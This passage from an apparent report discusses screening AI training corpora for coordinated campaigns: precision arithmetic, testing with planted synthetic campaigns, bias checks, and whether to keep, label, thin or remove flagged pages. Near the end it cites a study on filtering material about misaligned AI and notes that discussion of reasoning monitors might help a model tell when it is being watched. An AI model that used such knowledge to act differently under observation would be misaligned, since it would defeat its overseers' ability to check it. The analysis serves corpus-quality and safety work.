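Finally, people review the clusters that the screen flags. Suppose there are 50,000 clusters, of which 50 are coordinated. The screen catches 90% of the coordinated clusters and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

0.90 × 50 + 0.02 × 49,950 = 45 + 999 = 1,044 flagged clusters

Only 45 of the 1,044 flagged clusters are coordinated (a precision of 4.3%). At 15 minutes each, reviewing them all would take one person 261 hours, or about six and a half working weeks. That is nearly six hours for every coordinated cluster found, and many of those could be open letters or advertising.

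The same screen would flag 1,000 clusters even if none in the corpus were coordinated, so a developer can't treat that number as evidence of a problem.

The false-positive rate has a large effect on the workload. The next table keeps the other invented figures the same.

| False-positive rate | Clusters flagged | Share that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,044 | 4.3% | 261 hours |
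| 0.5% | 295 | 15% | 74 hours |
| 0.1% | 95 | 47% | 24 hours |

Raising the threshold would lower the rate but would probably reduce recall too. It would be better to add another kind of evidence, such as a record of which sites repeatedly carry the same texts. Fifteen minutes is only enough for triage. A reviewer can recognise a press release in that time, but attributing a covert campaign may take months.

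### Testing the screen with planted campaigns

A developer can't calculate the screen's recall directly without a full list of the coordinated clusters in a corpus, but could estimate it by planting synthetic campaigns in a copy of the corpus and counting how many the screen finds. The copy should never be used for training.

The planted campaigns should vary in ways that affect detection. Some could repeat the same article on every site, while others could use text made by filling in a template, rewording a source or giving a language model the same instructions each time. They should also differ in size, because a message on five sites is much harder to notice than one on 200. The planted pages need plausible web addresses and ordinary surrounding text, and they should go through deduplication like any other page.

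Different people should create the test campaigns and tune the screen. It would also help to write the texts with several language models, because a screen that has learned one model's style may do well on the test by recognising it but miss a campaign written by humans.

If a screen finds 45 of 50 planted campaigns, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. The developer should also report results for each type of campaign, because a screen could find every copied campaign, miss most of the reworded ones, and still reach 90% overall.

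Planted campaigns measure only recall, so the developer also needs examples that the screen should not flag. These should be harder than the random pairs in D3lta's test. Such hard negatives would include independent reports on the same model release, fact-checks of a planted claim, and separate essays about the paperclip thought experiment. Open letters could form their own category because they are coordinated but not covert.

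Hard negatives show where the screen fails, but they would exaggerate its false-positive rate across the whole corpus, so the developer needs a random sample to estimate that rate. If the screen wrongly flags 10 of 500 randomly sampled ordinary clusters, the estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1% to 3.6%. In the worked example, the screen could then raise roughly 540 to 1,800 false alarms, and the review could take 150 to 470 hours.

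The test should also check for political bias. A developer could plant pairs of campaigns that copy text in the same way and on the same number of sites, with one campaign in each pair arguing for strict AI regulation and the other against it. The screen should flag both sides equally often. If it flags the pro-regulation campaigns more often, something other than coordination is affecting the result.

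Known campaigns provide a more realistic check, but there are few of them. The developer could withhold some of the articles that Urban Legend's influencers promoted, then see whether the clustering and publisher counts find them without seeds. This works only if an article appears on several sites in the corpus. If it appeared once and the influencers promoted it on X, the corpus may contain nothing for the screen to detect.

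### Keep, label, thin or remove

A developer who confirms that a cluster is coordinated still has to decide what to do with it.

| Response | What the developer does | Where it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Leaves the pages unchanged | Open letters, ordinary quotation, unresolved cases | Repetition may make a claim seem widely held |
| Label | Adds a note on the source or sponsorship | Paid articles and state media with a known origin | Models may ignore the note, and it may be wrong |
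| Thin | Keeps one or a few copies | One message on many sites with the same owner | Rewordings may contain different facts |
| Remove | Deletes every matching page | Fabricated sites with little other value | Models lose the claim, and errors delete sincere writing |

Thinning follows most directly from the reason for screening. If one owner publishes 60 versions of a claim, keeping one of them preserves the claim without making it look like the opinion of 60 people. Pages by 40 unrelated writers who make the same claim should all stay. Ordinary deduplication already thins exact copies, so the main change would be to thin rewordings too, where mistakes are more likely.

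Labelling preserves more information. Tice and colleagues suggest adding new context to existing discussion of misaligned AI, but they did not test this. A developer could train small models on labelled and unlabelled versions of the same articles to test whether the labels matter.

Their experiment also offers some evidence on removal. Filtering with the blocklist barely reduced general ability, with average benchmark scores falling from 0.49 to 0.48, but it reduced misaligned choices far less than adding examples of good behaviour did. After post-training, combining the two methods worked only slightly better than adding examples alone. The researchers still think it is useful to filter some material, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which might help a model work out when someone is watching.

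A developer that adds millions of documents portraying AI favourably to its training data is also making a coordinated effort to shape what a model learns about AI. The developer has a legitimate reason to do this, but should disclose and document the practice if it expects the same from others. Otherwise, it could remove an advocacy group's stories about well-behaved AI for being coordinated, then add similar stories of its own without disclosing them.

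The most serious risk of removal is that AI companies would delete sincere criticism of AI. In the worked example, automatically removing everything the screen flags would delete 999 innocent clusters along with 45 coordinated ones. Critics' writing may be especially likely to be flagged by mistake, because campaigners sign joint letters, reuse each other's arguments and quote the same warnings. Companies also have a commercial interest in how their models describe the industry, so even honest mistakes would look self-serving.

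An opponent could also exploit the screen. Someone who wanted a critic's essay out of the training data could make it look like part of a campaign by copying it onto 40 worthless websites. A fake critic such as "Jonathan Doomer" could have a similar effect if reviewers began to treat his arguments as signs of manipulation. To guard against this, a developer should delete duplicates of a text, not every text that makes the same claim, and keep the earliest version it can verify. It should also record each removal and the reason for it, so outside reviewers can check whether the deleted pages came mostly from one side.
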